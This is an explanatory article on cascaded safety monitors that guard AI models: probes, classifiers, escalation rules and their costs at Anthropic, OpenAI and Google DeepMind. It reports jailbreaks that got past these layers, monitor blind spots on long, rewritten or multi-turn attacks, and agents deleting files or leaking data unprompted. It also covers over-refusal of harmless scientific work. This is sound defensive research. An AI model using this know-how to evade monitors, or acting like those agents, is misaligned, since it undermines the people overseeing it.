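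The tests also changed between systems. The separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade guarded Claude Opus 4, and the probe system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't expect the difference in models to matter much, because the earlier paper found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. For the cascade and the probe system, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers practice questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They paid more for universal attacks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Practice material and a larger prize should make attackers more successful, but smaller rewards for partial attacks could discourage people from reporting them, and it isn't possible to tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

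The results for universal jailbreaks were similar. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. No attack on the probe system did in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. For the cascade, the paper uses a test that is harder for attackers to pass, which requires matching an unguarded model's detail on every question. No attack in the bounty programme passed it. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort, so whether a bounty programme finds any depends partly on who takes part.

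### How the probe works

Anthropic had tried probes a year earlier, in the cheap-monitors study. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for ways to detect prompts about biological weapons by reusing the generator's computation. They trained linear probes, which take a learned weighted sum of the generator's activations. They also retrained only the generator's last layer as a classifier, leaving the earlier layers shared. For comparison, they trained separate classifiers that used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the generator.

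Retraining one layer worked about as well as using a separate classifier with a 25% compute overhead. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. The best probes performed between the classifiers with 2% and 9% overheads. Anthropic kept the true overheads confidential, but the study uses illustrative figures of 4.25% for the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probes that needed the least compute. As the first stage of a cascade, either method reduced the compute needed to use a full-sized classifier more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

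A probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined its scores over a long prompt. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because thousands of harmless tokens could dilute the score of a short dangerous passage. A probe that kept a running average over recent tokens and reported the highest value avoided this problem. None of these monitors had been tested against attackers trying to beat them. The human attacks in the test set had targeted other classifiers on other models.

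The 2026 probe reads the activations at every layer of the generator and produces a score at every token as the generator writes its answer. The score is a logit, which is positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues changed the usual training method in two ways.

The first was smoothing. During training, the probe's score at each position is the average of the logits for the latest 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of +10 and the other 15 have −4, the average is about −3.1, so a single odd token doesn't trigger a flag, though 16 suspicious tokens in a row would. In deployment, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average instead, so the system stores only one number between tokens.

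The second change deals with a problem in the labels. Each training example has a single label for the entire exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Suppose two exchanges open identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training treats every position alike, so it pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead weight the training loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, at each position t by

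w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed logit at that position, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. If 1,000 positions score −4 and 20 score +3, the 20 carry about 96% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe then pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless one, a confident false alarm carries most of the weight and attracts a heavy penalty. That suits a monitor that can stop an answer at any token, where one false alarm is enough to spoil the whole reply.

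Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used to train any of the classifiers. With all monitors set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Removing either smoothing or weighting made the probe less effective, and removing both made it least effective. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so its low refusal rate on general conversation again understated the rate for scientists.

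### Combining the probe with a classifier

For the exchanges that the probe escalates, the final score in the production system is

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The probe's score still counts after it escalates an exchange, unlike the first stage's score in a simple cascade. If the probe's logit is +4 and the classifier's is −2, the combined score is +1.3, and with a blocking threshold of zero the system would block an exchange that the classifier alone would have cleared. An exchange that the probe scores below the escalation threshold still does not reach the classifier.

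Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had suggested carrying the first stage's score into the second in this way. In Google DeepMind's cascade, by contrast, the probe alone decides the clearest cases, both harmful and harmless. OpenAI's first tier checks only whether a conversation is about biology.

To find out why the probe and the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 worked well together, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared the scores that these two monitors and the smaller external classifier gave to the jailbreak attempts. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors rank the same cases by how suspicious they are. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than the two external classifiers did. The ensemble of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either alone, whereas combining the two external classifiers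 helped only modestly. The probe ensemble also cost less to run, since it needed only one external model.

This is what Littlewood and Miller's result suggests two different methods could achieve. It is more striking here because the probe could easily have learned the external classifiers' mistakes. It was trained on the same data, and its labels came from a constitutional classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. Reading the generator's activations seems to have given the probe different information.

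The source of the difference is uncertain, though, because the probe reads a larger model than either external classifier is built on. Its advantage could come partly from that model's greater knowledge rather than from access to its internal state. Testing an external classifier as large as the generator would help to separate the two explanations, but it would require the extra compute that Anthropic is trying to avoid.

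Rank correlation also differs from φ because it covers the full range of scores, while φ depends only on which cases fall below each monitor's threshold. Two monitors could rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few, and in a system that misses only 1% or 2% of attacks, those few determine the joint miss rate. The ensemble's better performance is therefore stronger evidence that the two monitors complement each other than the rank correlation is.

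The researchers chose the weighting for each pair of monitors to minimise successful attacks on the test set, then reported results on the same set, which makes any ensemble look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The bias is probably small, because they chose only one number per pair and equal weighting did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. They chose the weighting for the pair of external classifiers in the same way, and that pair still gained less.

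A larger uncertainty is how well the result holds up against attackers trying to beat both monitors at once. On a fixed collection of 7,000 exchanges, a cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier outperformed the Haiku classifier alone at a hundredth of its cost. For live use, Anthropic settled on escalating 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the saving to about 18-fold. Attackers in the bounty programme did face the complete system, but the one serious vulnerability that emerged is too little evidence to show how much the probe contributed.

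### The share of serving costs

Relative compute compares monitors with each other, but a company deciding whether to run them also needs to know how much compute they add to the generator's. Anthropic estimates that the newest system would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the fall may reflect the change of generator, because the same monitor adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

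Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a higher figure in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference, or running a trained model, in some models. Both figures can be true, since 1% is an estimate for one system on one large model, and 5% describes the models where the share is highest. Some of those models may have used older classifiers or been cheaper to serve.

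Amodei writes that this spending cuts into the company's margins, and worries that competitors could save money by dropping their classifiers, since nothing requires them to keep them. They have much less incentive to do so when the overhead is 1% rather than 24%. This may be the most important practical consequence of the cheaper design, because companies competing on price are more likely to keep a safeguard that costs little.

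### False refusals on the newest models

Anthropic has used classifiers more widely, and accepted more false alarms, on its most capable models. It sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

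*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on the model by about 85% to reduce false positives, but continued to bar work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. If Anthropic still considered the model safe to offer without those blocks, most of the original ones were probably false positives. A 0.05% refusal rate on one model's general traffic is evidently a poor guide to how often biologists will be refused on another.

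Anthropic has deliberately kept its cybersecurity classifiers cautious. In its September 2026 system card (a report on safety tests) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it says the classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's because, according to Anthropic, the new model is better at cyberattacks. An attack the classifier misses could do more damage with a more capable model, which justifies a lower threshold for blocking even if the classifier is no less accurate.

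Some refusals come from the model itself rather than from a classifier. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports very low rates of over-refusal on harmless prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. That result covers only the model's own responses, so a model can score well while its classifiers still block a working virologist's harmless requests. Access to Mythos lets such a person avoid the false alarms without Anthropic loosening the threshold for everyone else.

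## OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI also screens its models' traffic with a cascade, but its first stage checks for a subject, while Anthropic's checks for harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the design for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could as a precaution.

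The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether user messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer are about biology. Anything about biology goes to the second tier, a reasoning model that assigns it to a category in a written taxonomy. One category covers help with weapons that has no likely legitimate use. Another covers dual-use work, which is practical help with dangerous organisms that could serve vaccine research as well as an attack. A third covers general scientific explanation, which the user is allowed to see.

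OpenAI acknowledges that a user may briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the agent's reasoning before the system blocks the final answer, but it expects these summaries to contain too little detail to be dangerous.

### Detecting a topic or detecting harm

It is easier to tell whether a text concerns biology than whether it would help someone build a weapon. Whether a text concerns biology also doesn't depend on the policy, so OpenAI can change which help it allows without retraining the first tier.

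The drawback is that the second tier's workload grows with the subject's share of traffic. On content resembling ordinary traffic, the topic classifier flagged 96.0% of the biology exchanges. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 73.7%. It therefore escalates about 1.3 exchanges (0.960 divided by 0.737) for every one that concerns biology. If 2% of traffic concerned biology, the reasoning model would read 2.6% of all exchanges, and nearly all of those would be harmless. That is still less than the 5.5% that Anthropic's probe escalates, so a topic classifier can cost less to run when the topic is rare. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers for cybersecurity. Because that subject overlaps with ordinary programming, the classifier probably escalates a much larger share of traffic.

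A topic filter also does little to reduce false refusals for biologists, although it does protect people who ask about other subjects. It is meant to flag every biology question, harmless or not, so a virologist's false-refusal rate is almost the same as if the reasoning model read everything. A first stage that screened for harm would clear some of those questions before the second stage could misjudge them.

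### Recall of the two tiers together

The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult material, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline dual-use cases, all labelled by biology experts. The monitor probably catches a larger share of plainly harmful answers. The precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how much of the test set was harmful. If half of it was, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the permitted cases. OpenAI says it prioritized recall and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

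If the two tiers miss exchanges independently, the cascade catches 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%, of harmful exchanges. If the reasoning model would also have missed everything the classifier misses, the cascade catches 83.8%. In the worst case, the classifier misses only exchanges that the reasoning model would have caught, and recall is 79.8%. Correlation hardly matters here because it changes recall by at most four percentage points. A perfect topic classifier would also add at most four points, so any larger gain has to come from the reasoning model.

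The 96.0% used in this calculation may not apply, because it is the classifier's recall on biology in general. OpenAI chose the threshold to find at least 95% of that content. A blunt request for help with a pathogen should be easier to recognise as biology than a passing remark about vitamins, but a disguised request could be much harder. The cascade's recall on disguised requests could be no higher than the classifier's.

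In 2025 OpenAI published recall for each tier but not for the two combined. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), issued three weeks after the first card, repeats its figures because GPT-5 used the same monitors and OpenAI did not retest them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave an early figure of 93.5% for its safeguards' recall on important prompts from red-teamers, people it recruits to attack its systems. The red-teamers were attempting six tasks modelled on novel biological threats, so the increase from about 80% could come from easier prompts as well as from better monitors.

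OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports end-to-end performance for the two tiers together, so there is no need to assume how much their failures overlap. The test cases are again chosen to be difficult, combining borderline or risky cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI has not yet seen in use. The result therefore measures how the two tiers perform on hard cases and doesn't estimate how much real misuse they stop.

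SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards, so its results cover the model's refusals as well as the monitors. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The remaining 17.1% is not a rate of dangerous answers, because the answers a model gives vary considerably in risk, as SecureBio noted when testing Sol. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

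OpenAI has also changed the first tier. For Astra, it runs two kinds of topic classifier, one of which reads the generator's activations, and escalates an exchange if any classifier flags it. This catches some exchanges the first tier would otherwise miss, but sends more exchanges to the second. In higher-risk uses, another activation classifier detects signs that the model is about to write something harmful. The system then pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI has added this harm detector, of the kind Anthropic uses, while keeping its topic filter.

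### Refusal training and the monitors

OpenAI's first defence is the generator's own training. ChatGPT agent responded safely to 87.9% of challenging prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates, and to 96.9% of a risky sample resembling real traffic. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside commentary, points out that the figures for training and for the monitor come from different test sets. They therefore can't show whether the two fail together. Multiplying the 12.1% of failures on the harder set by the 19.6% that the monitors would miss if independent gives 2.4%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often both defences fail.

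φ is also an awkward measure for this pair. When the generator refuses, there is no harmful answer for an output monitor to catch or miss. What matters is the share of harmful answers that the monitor misses once the generator has already failed, and the GPT-5 tests provide some evidence on that.

In one test, attackers recruited through Gray Swan, a security company, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, which fell into six groups. OpenAI examined ten examples from each group. Its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two were harmless answers that had been graded incorrectly. In another test, 19 biologists spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three contained specific, usable information, and the monitor would have blocked all three.

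Catching 58 out of 58 examples is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, if the examples are independent. They probably aren't, since examples in the same group share a method. If each group passes or fails as a whole, the sample amounts to six successes, and the monitor could miss as many as 46% of methods. The attackers earned credit for getting past the generator, and OpenAI worked out afterwards what the monitor would have done, so attackers who tried to defeat both layers could do better.

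The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had access to the monitors' design, the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's content policy. It found several jailbreaks that defeated GPT-5's refusals. The monitor flagged the output of most of them, but one got past every layer. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found a possible way past the monitoring in 80 hours, though it made the answers substantially worse. FAR.AI had earlier warned that ChatGPT agent relied so heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could be a single point of failure.

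The GPT-5.5 tests gave similar evidence. According to OpenAI, persistent experts could make the model fail on biology, but the reasoning monitor identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. On cybersecurity, the UK institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured.

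All these tests show that the layers can fail together, but none gives a joint failure rate for a determined attacker. According to its Astra card, OpenAI trains the generator's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training should prevent some shared mistakes, but not those due to the difficulty effect. OpenAI also based ChatGPT agent's refusal training and its monitors on the same biological taxonomy, so both could miss a danger that the taxonomy omits.

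### Bans and human review

OpenAI can also act against the account. Automated systems search conversations for signs of misuse, and experts in biological threats review some cases. OpenAI may then ban the user and, in extreme cases, tell the police. With Astra, it can instead switch a risky account to a stricter setting in which the model refuses more kinds of requests.

Bans make the search for a jailbreak riskier. OpenAI argues that developing the one attack that passed every layer of GPT-5 would have raised many flags and eventually led to a ban. If each failed attempt independently had an 80% chance of raising a flag, an attacker would make five without being flagged about 3 times in 10,000. This protection ends once an attack reliably gets past the monitors, because it no longer raises the flags that enforcement depends on. A separate search of the conversations would then have to find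 it. Human reviewers have the same limitation because they mostly see what an automated system has selected.

OpenAI tested its enforcement on two days of red-team traffic. The system put every active red-teamer in the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. The red-teamers were attacking the product as their job, so the test doesn't show how well enforcement would find someone who asked a few careful questions a week. AI Lab Watch doubts that bans will be effective. OpenAI says it has measures against people who return under other accounts, but the red-team test did not evaluate those measures.

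### Monitoring the model's own conduct

The two tiers guard against users who want something harmful. An agent can also do harm that nobody requested, such as deleting files or sending out private data without permission. OpenAI already monitored its internal agents for such misconduct. With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it extended the monitoring to all tool-using inference in external deployment, "with significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

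A topic filter wouldn't help here, because an agent may overstep while doing any kind of work. Monitoring only the exchanges in which the model uses tools is a rough first stage that costs nothing, but coding agents use tools constantly and produce long records. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the conversation and the chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts), which probably accounts for much of the cost. OpenAI doesn't name the monitoring model or state its cost in its description of the system, so that cost can't be compared with the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its newest classifiers.

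Coverage depends on how customers reach the model. The system works in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and in the Responses API, one of the interfaces that connect other companies' software to the model. OpenAI leaves out an older interface, Chat Completions, because the model can't reason and use tools there at the same time. Some Responses API requests carry nothing that links them to each other. The monitor checks each of these and can send an alert, but it can't assemble them into a full record of what the agent did or pause the work.

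The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, which avoids delaying the agent, but OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can review the explanation and resume. Codex separately has a second model review certain commands before they run.

The available recall figures come from the internal version. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitor caught 100.0% and 99.1% of cases in two sets of staged sabotage. OpenAI also tested the monitor on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3 for severity on a 0-to-4 scale. The monitor rated each one ten times, and 97.6% of its ratings were at least 3. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. These results predate Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI says is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

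The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. To simulate these, OpenAI removed each known category from the monitor's instructions and had it rate examples of that category again. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they would probably miss most cases of a new kind of misconduct.

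Lowering the threshold would recover most of these cases but take up much more of reviewers' time. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, on 50,319 internal coding tasks, 42 tasks received a flag of severity 3 and none received a 4. Flags of severity 1 or 2 appeared on 14.8% of tasks, or about 7,400. To limit the number of cases people must review, OpenAI was still developing another stage of the cascade in April, which would pick out the low-severity cases that look new and pass only those to a person.

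## Google DeepMind's probes and the choice of what to escalate

When a cheap monitor passes cases to a more expensive one, the developer needs a rule for which cases to pass on. The rule for OpenAI's topic classifier is simple, since it passes on everything about a subject. If the first monitor scores harm instead, the developer can choose from several rules, and the best one depends on the mistakes each monitor makes.

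### What the Gemini probes read

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they can closely resemble a security engineer's, and both resemble ordinary programming. The probes use only the prompt. For each token, a probe feeds Gemini's activations from one layer, halfway through the model, into a small neural network. It then combines the results for all the tokens into a single score.

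The 3,175 training prompts were nearly all short, but Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and programmers may paste in whole code repositories. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers surrounded short requests with code. The resulting harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Probes that worked on short prompts often failed on the long ones, as the table shows. "Rewritten attacks" are malicious requests that another model disguised. The weighted error combines the error rates on all nine test sets, with the most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

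| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
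| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack, because averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal, as Anthropic had found in its earlier study of low-compute monitors. An attention probe did little better. It learns how much weight to give each token, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

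Anthropic's remedy, reporting the highest running average, had the opposite fault on Gemini's traffic: it flagged too much harmless text. A very long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce one high value, and the probe flagged 13.6% of these prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe, which slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and outputs the highest average. It greatly reduced both faults. A related design, MultiMax, takes the highest token score under each of several learned scoring rules and adds these scores. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at versions of MultiMax.

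Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but training was 22 times as expensive. Better probe designs helped much less with other changes in traffic. The rolling attention probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

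### How the Gemini cascade decides

The cascade uses the differences between the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash is a somewhat better monitor by weighted error, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. On about 17,000 prompts that used known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%, but on the rewritten attacks the probe missed twice as many as Flash.

The probe alone decides the prompts that score below one threshold or above another, and the language model decides the rest.

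To set the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a hypothetical system in which the language model reads every prompt in a labelled validation set. They sort the prompts by probe score, then replace the language model's decisions with the probe's, one group of consecutive prompts at a time. The probe clears groups taken from the low end of the scores and flags those taken from the high end. Each replacement saves language-model calls and changes the error by the difference between the probe's mistakes and the language model's on those prompts. The method always chooses the replacement that adds the least error per call saved, which gives the lowest error available at each cost.

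Some of these savings also reduce the error, because the probe is right on some prompts that the language model gets wrong. The cascade therefore does best when the language model reads only part of the traffic. The earlier rule that a cascade catches no more harm than its weaker stage applies when the first stage clears everything it doesn't escalate, but here the probe can also flag a prompt without sending it to the language model.

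The probe and Flash cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe costs almost nothing, so the cascade cost formula implies that Flash was reading about 2% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues give the share that minimizes error as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, which would make the cascade about 12 or 33 times cheaper than Flash alone. The confidence intervals for most of these systems overlap, so there is only weak evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash, but much stronger evidence that it is far cheaper at similar accuracy. Google has since put misuse probes into live versions of Gemini.

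### The highest scores or the middle ones

Anthropic's probe-first system escalates the exchanges that its probe scores highest. A system could instead escalate the ones its probe is least certain about. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on conversations where a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice.

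The researchers trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. They tested it on 6,461 conversations from six other datasets, including medical notes, tool use and attempts to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled each conversation as high-stakes or low-stakes, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones and balanced the rest so that half were high-stakes. Given one conversation of each kind, the probe scored the high-stakes one higher about 92% of the time, a measure called AUROC, on which random guessing would get 50%. But with false alarms held to 1%, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

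For the cascade, McKenzie and colleagues ranked the conversations by probe score and sent a fixed share, from 10% to 100%, to a second model. They tried sending those with the highest scores, the lowest scores and the scores nearest the median. They used the median instead of 0.5 because the probe's scores didn't match real probabilities. Sending the conversations nearest the median and averaging the probe's scores with the second model's gave the most consistent results, but they published no figures for the other rules.

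With this method, a cascade that sent only 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters performed as well as that model did when it read all of them. Many cascades beat both the probe and the second model, including some in which the second model was worse than the probe. But using a prompted Gemma model with 1 billion parameters made the results much worse. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, although one came close at a fraction of the cost.

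The median rule's success probably depends on the balanced test data. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median lies near the boundary between the two kinds. In live traffic, where harm is rare, the median exchange is plainly harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exchanges are harmful and the probe ranks them all among its top 1,000. A developer who can escalate 1,000 exchanges would include all 100 harmful ones by choosing those with the highest scores, but none by choosing those nearest the median. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend the median rule for a deployed system.

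Sending the second model the exchanges with the highest probe scores works well when harm is rare, because it checks the exchanges that would otherwise become false alarms. However, attacks with low scores never reach the second model, and the method also uses calls on exchanges that the probe has already judged correctly.

### Predicting where the second model will help

Both of those rules consider only the first monitor. A second opinion is useful only if it is better than the first, and Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, trained a separate probe to predict when it will be. They define the delegation value of a case as

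v = P₂(correct label) − P₁(correct label)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the probe and the second model give to the correct label. If a case is harmful and the probe puts the chance of harm at 0.2 while the second model puts it at 0.9, the value is +0.7. If the same case is harmless, the value is −0.7, because the second model would replace a good answer with a bad one.

The correct label is unknown when a case arrives, so the researchers calculate v for labelled examples and train a delegation probe to predict v from the same activations that the safety probe uses. If the predicted value is above a threshold, the system escalates the case and replaces the safety probe's score with the second model's.

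Two of their test cases show how the delegation probe differs from the median rule. In the first, the safety probe correctly gave a report on a wrist scan a low score of 0.051, but the second model wrongly rated it high-stakes with near certainty. The safety probe's score was close enough to the median that the median rule escalated the report and got the wrong result. In the second, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The safety probe gave a confident but wrong score, which was far from the median, so the median rule didn't escalate the request. The delegation probe correctly escalated the car request and not the scan report.

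Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues had used. The method beat the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy, with up to 35% of cases escalated to a strong second model, Gemma-3-27B. Most of the improvement came from choosing which cases to escalate, since a simpler version that used the delegation score to fill a fixed quota did almost as well.

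In another test, the second model was Llama-3.2-1B, which performed worse on average than the probe on all four datasets. The delegation probe still identified cases where Llama helped, and the system escalated only about 35% of cases even when allowed to escalate 80%. A fixed-quota rule has to keep escalating cases after the useful ones run out.

These cases are hard to predict, though. The rank correlation between predicted and true delegation values was only 0.33 with the strong model and 0.57 with the weak one.

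### Ten cases and three escalations

The following invented example has ten cases, five of them harmful, and a budget of three escalations. Each model's score is its estimated probability that a case is harmful, and a score above 0.5 counts as a flag.

| Case | Truth | Probe | Second model | Delegation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| B | Harmful | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.01 |
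| C | Harmless | 0.84 | 0.10 | +0.74 |
| D | Harmless | 0.66 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| E | Harmful | 0.55 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| F | Harmless | 0.46 | 0.15 | +0.31 |
| G | Harmful | 0.38 | 0.85 | +0.47 |
| H | Harmless | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| I | Harmful | 0.12 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| J | Harmless | 0.04 | 0.03 | +0.01 |

On its own, the probe misses G and I and wrongly flags C and D. The next table shows what happens when the second model's score replaces the probe's on the escalated cases. Averaging the two scores would give the same verdicts here.

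| Rule | Cases escalated | Harmful cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | None | G, I | C, D |
| Highest scores | A, B, C | G, I | D |
| Nearest the median | E, F, G | E, I | C, D |
| Highest delegation value | C, G, I | None | D |
| Escalate everything | All ten | E | D |

Sending the cases with the highest scores corrects one false alarm but wastes two calls on A and B, where the models agree. The median rule corrects G but introduces an error on E, which the probe had right. Choosing by delegation value corrects three mistakes with three calls and does better than paying for all ten calls.

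Google's two-threshold rule can't select C, G and I because they aren't adjacent in the probe's ranking. With a budget of three, it makes at least three mistakes in this example, wherever its thresholds are. The delegation probe has the advantage of a second signal, but using the true values in the example inflates that advantage. A real delegation probe has only its predictions, and could easily choose F over G.

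No rule corrects D, because both models are wrong about it.

### What the guarantees promise

A threshold that keeps escalations within a set limit on one sample may not do so on the next. Pona and colleagues handle this with a statistical method called Learn-then-Test. The developer chooses the limit, such as escalating at most 30% of cases, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 10%.

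The method needs labelled cases that neither probe was trained on. The developer uses one part of this data to compare 100 possible thresholds and discard any that cost more without performing better. The developer then tests the remaining thresholds on the other part, in order from the one that escalates least to the one that escalates most. A threshold passes if the data are strong enough to reject the possibility that its true escalation rate is above 30%, and testing stops at the first failure. Fixing the order in advance and stopping there keeps the chance of approving any threshold that exceeds this limit below 10%. Of the thresholds that pass, the developer uses the one that performed best on the first part.

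The test includes a safety margin. The researchers had about 555 cases for this step, and by the binomial formula, a threshold could pass for a 30% limit only if it escalated no more than about 27% of them. When they repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data, the chosen threshold exceeded the limit in 3% of trials with the strong second model and 4% with the weak one. The guarantee covers the average rate over all traffic, so escalations could still exceed 30% in a busy hour.

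The same procedure can guarantee performance and then minimise escalation. For a target of at least 80% accuracy, the chosen policy fell short in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% when the threshold was picked because it had reached 80% on the calibration data. But the procedure escalated 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach, and in a third of trials no threshold qualified.

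Accuracy is a poor target for a monitor of live traffic. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The method also works with other measures of error, so a developer could limit the miss rate instead, testing the monitor on harmful cases alone. For the developer to be 90% confident that the monitor misses no more than 5% of harmful cases, it would have to catch all of 45 randomly chosen ones, or all but a few of a larger sample.

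Both guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the later traffic are independent draws from the same distribution. That assumption fails when customers start using the product differently or attackers change their methods. In the Gemini study, the averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, and a developer who had calibrated only on short prompts would have had no warning of the difference. Developers can tell when escalations exceed the budget by counting them, which requires no labels, but they may not notice a higher miss rate until somebody labels new cases or finds the harm.

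### What a second model cannot correct

When the second model's verdict replaces the probe's, escalation corrects the cases that only the probe got wrong and adds a mistake for each escalated case that only the second model got wrong. Cases that both get wrong stay wrong, so the cascade misses every harmful case that both models miss, even with an unlimited budget and a perfect choice of cases to escalate.

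Two models that each miss 10% of harmful cases, with a miss correlation of 0.4, would together let 4.6% of those cases through according to the joint miss formula, no matter how much the developer spent.

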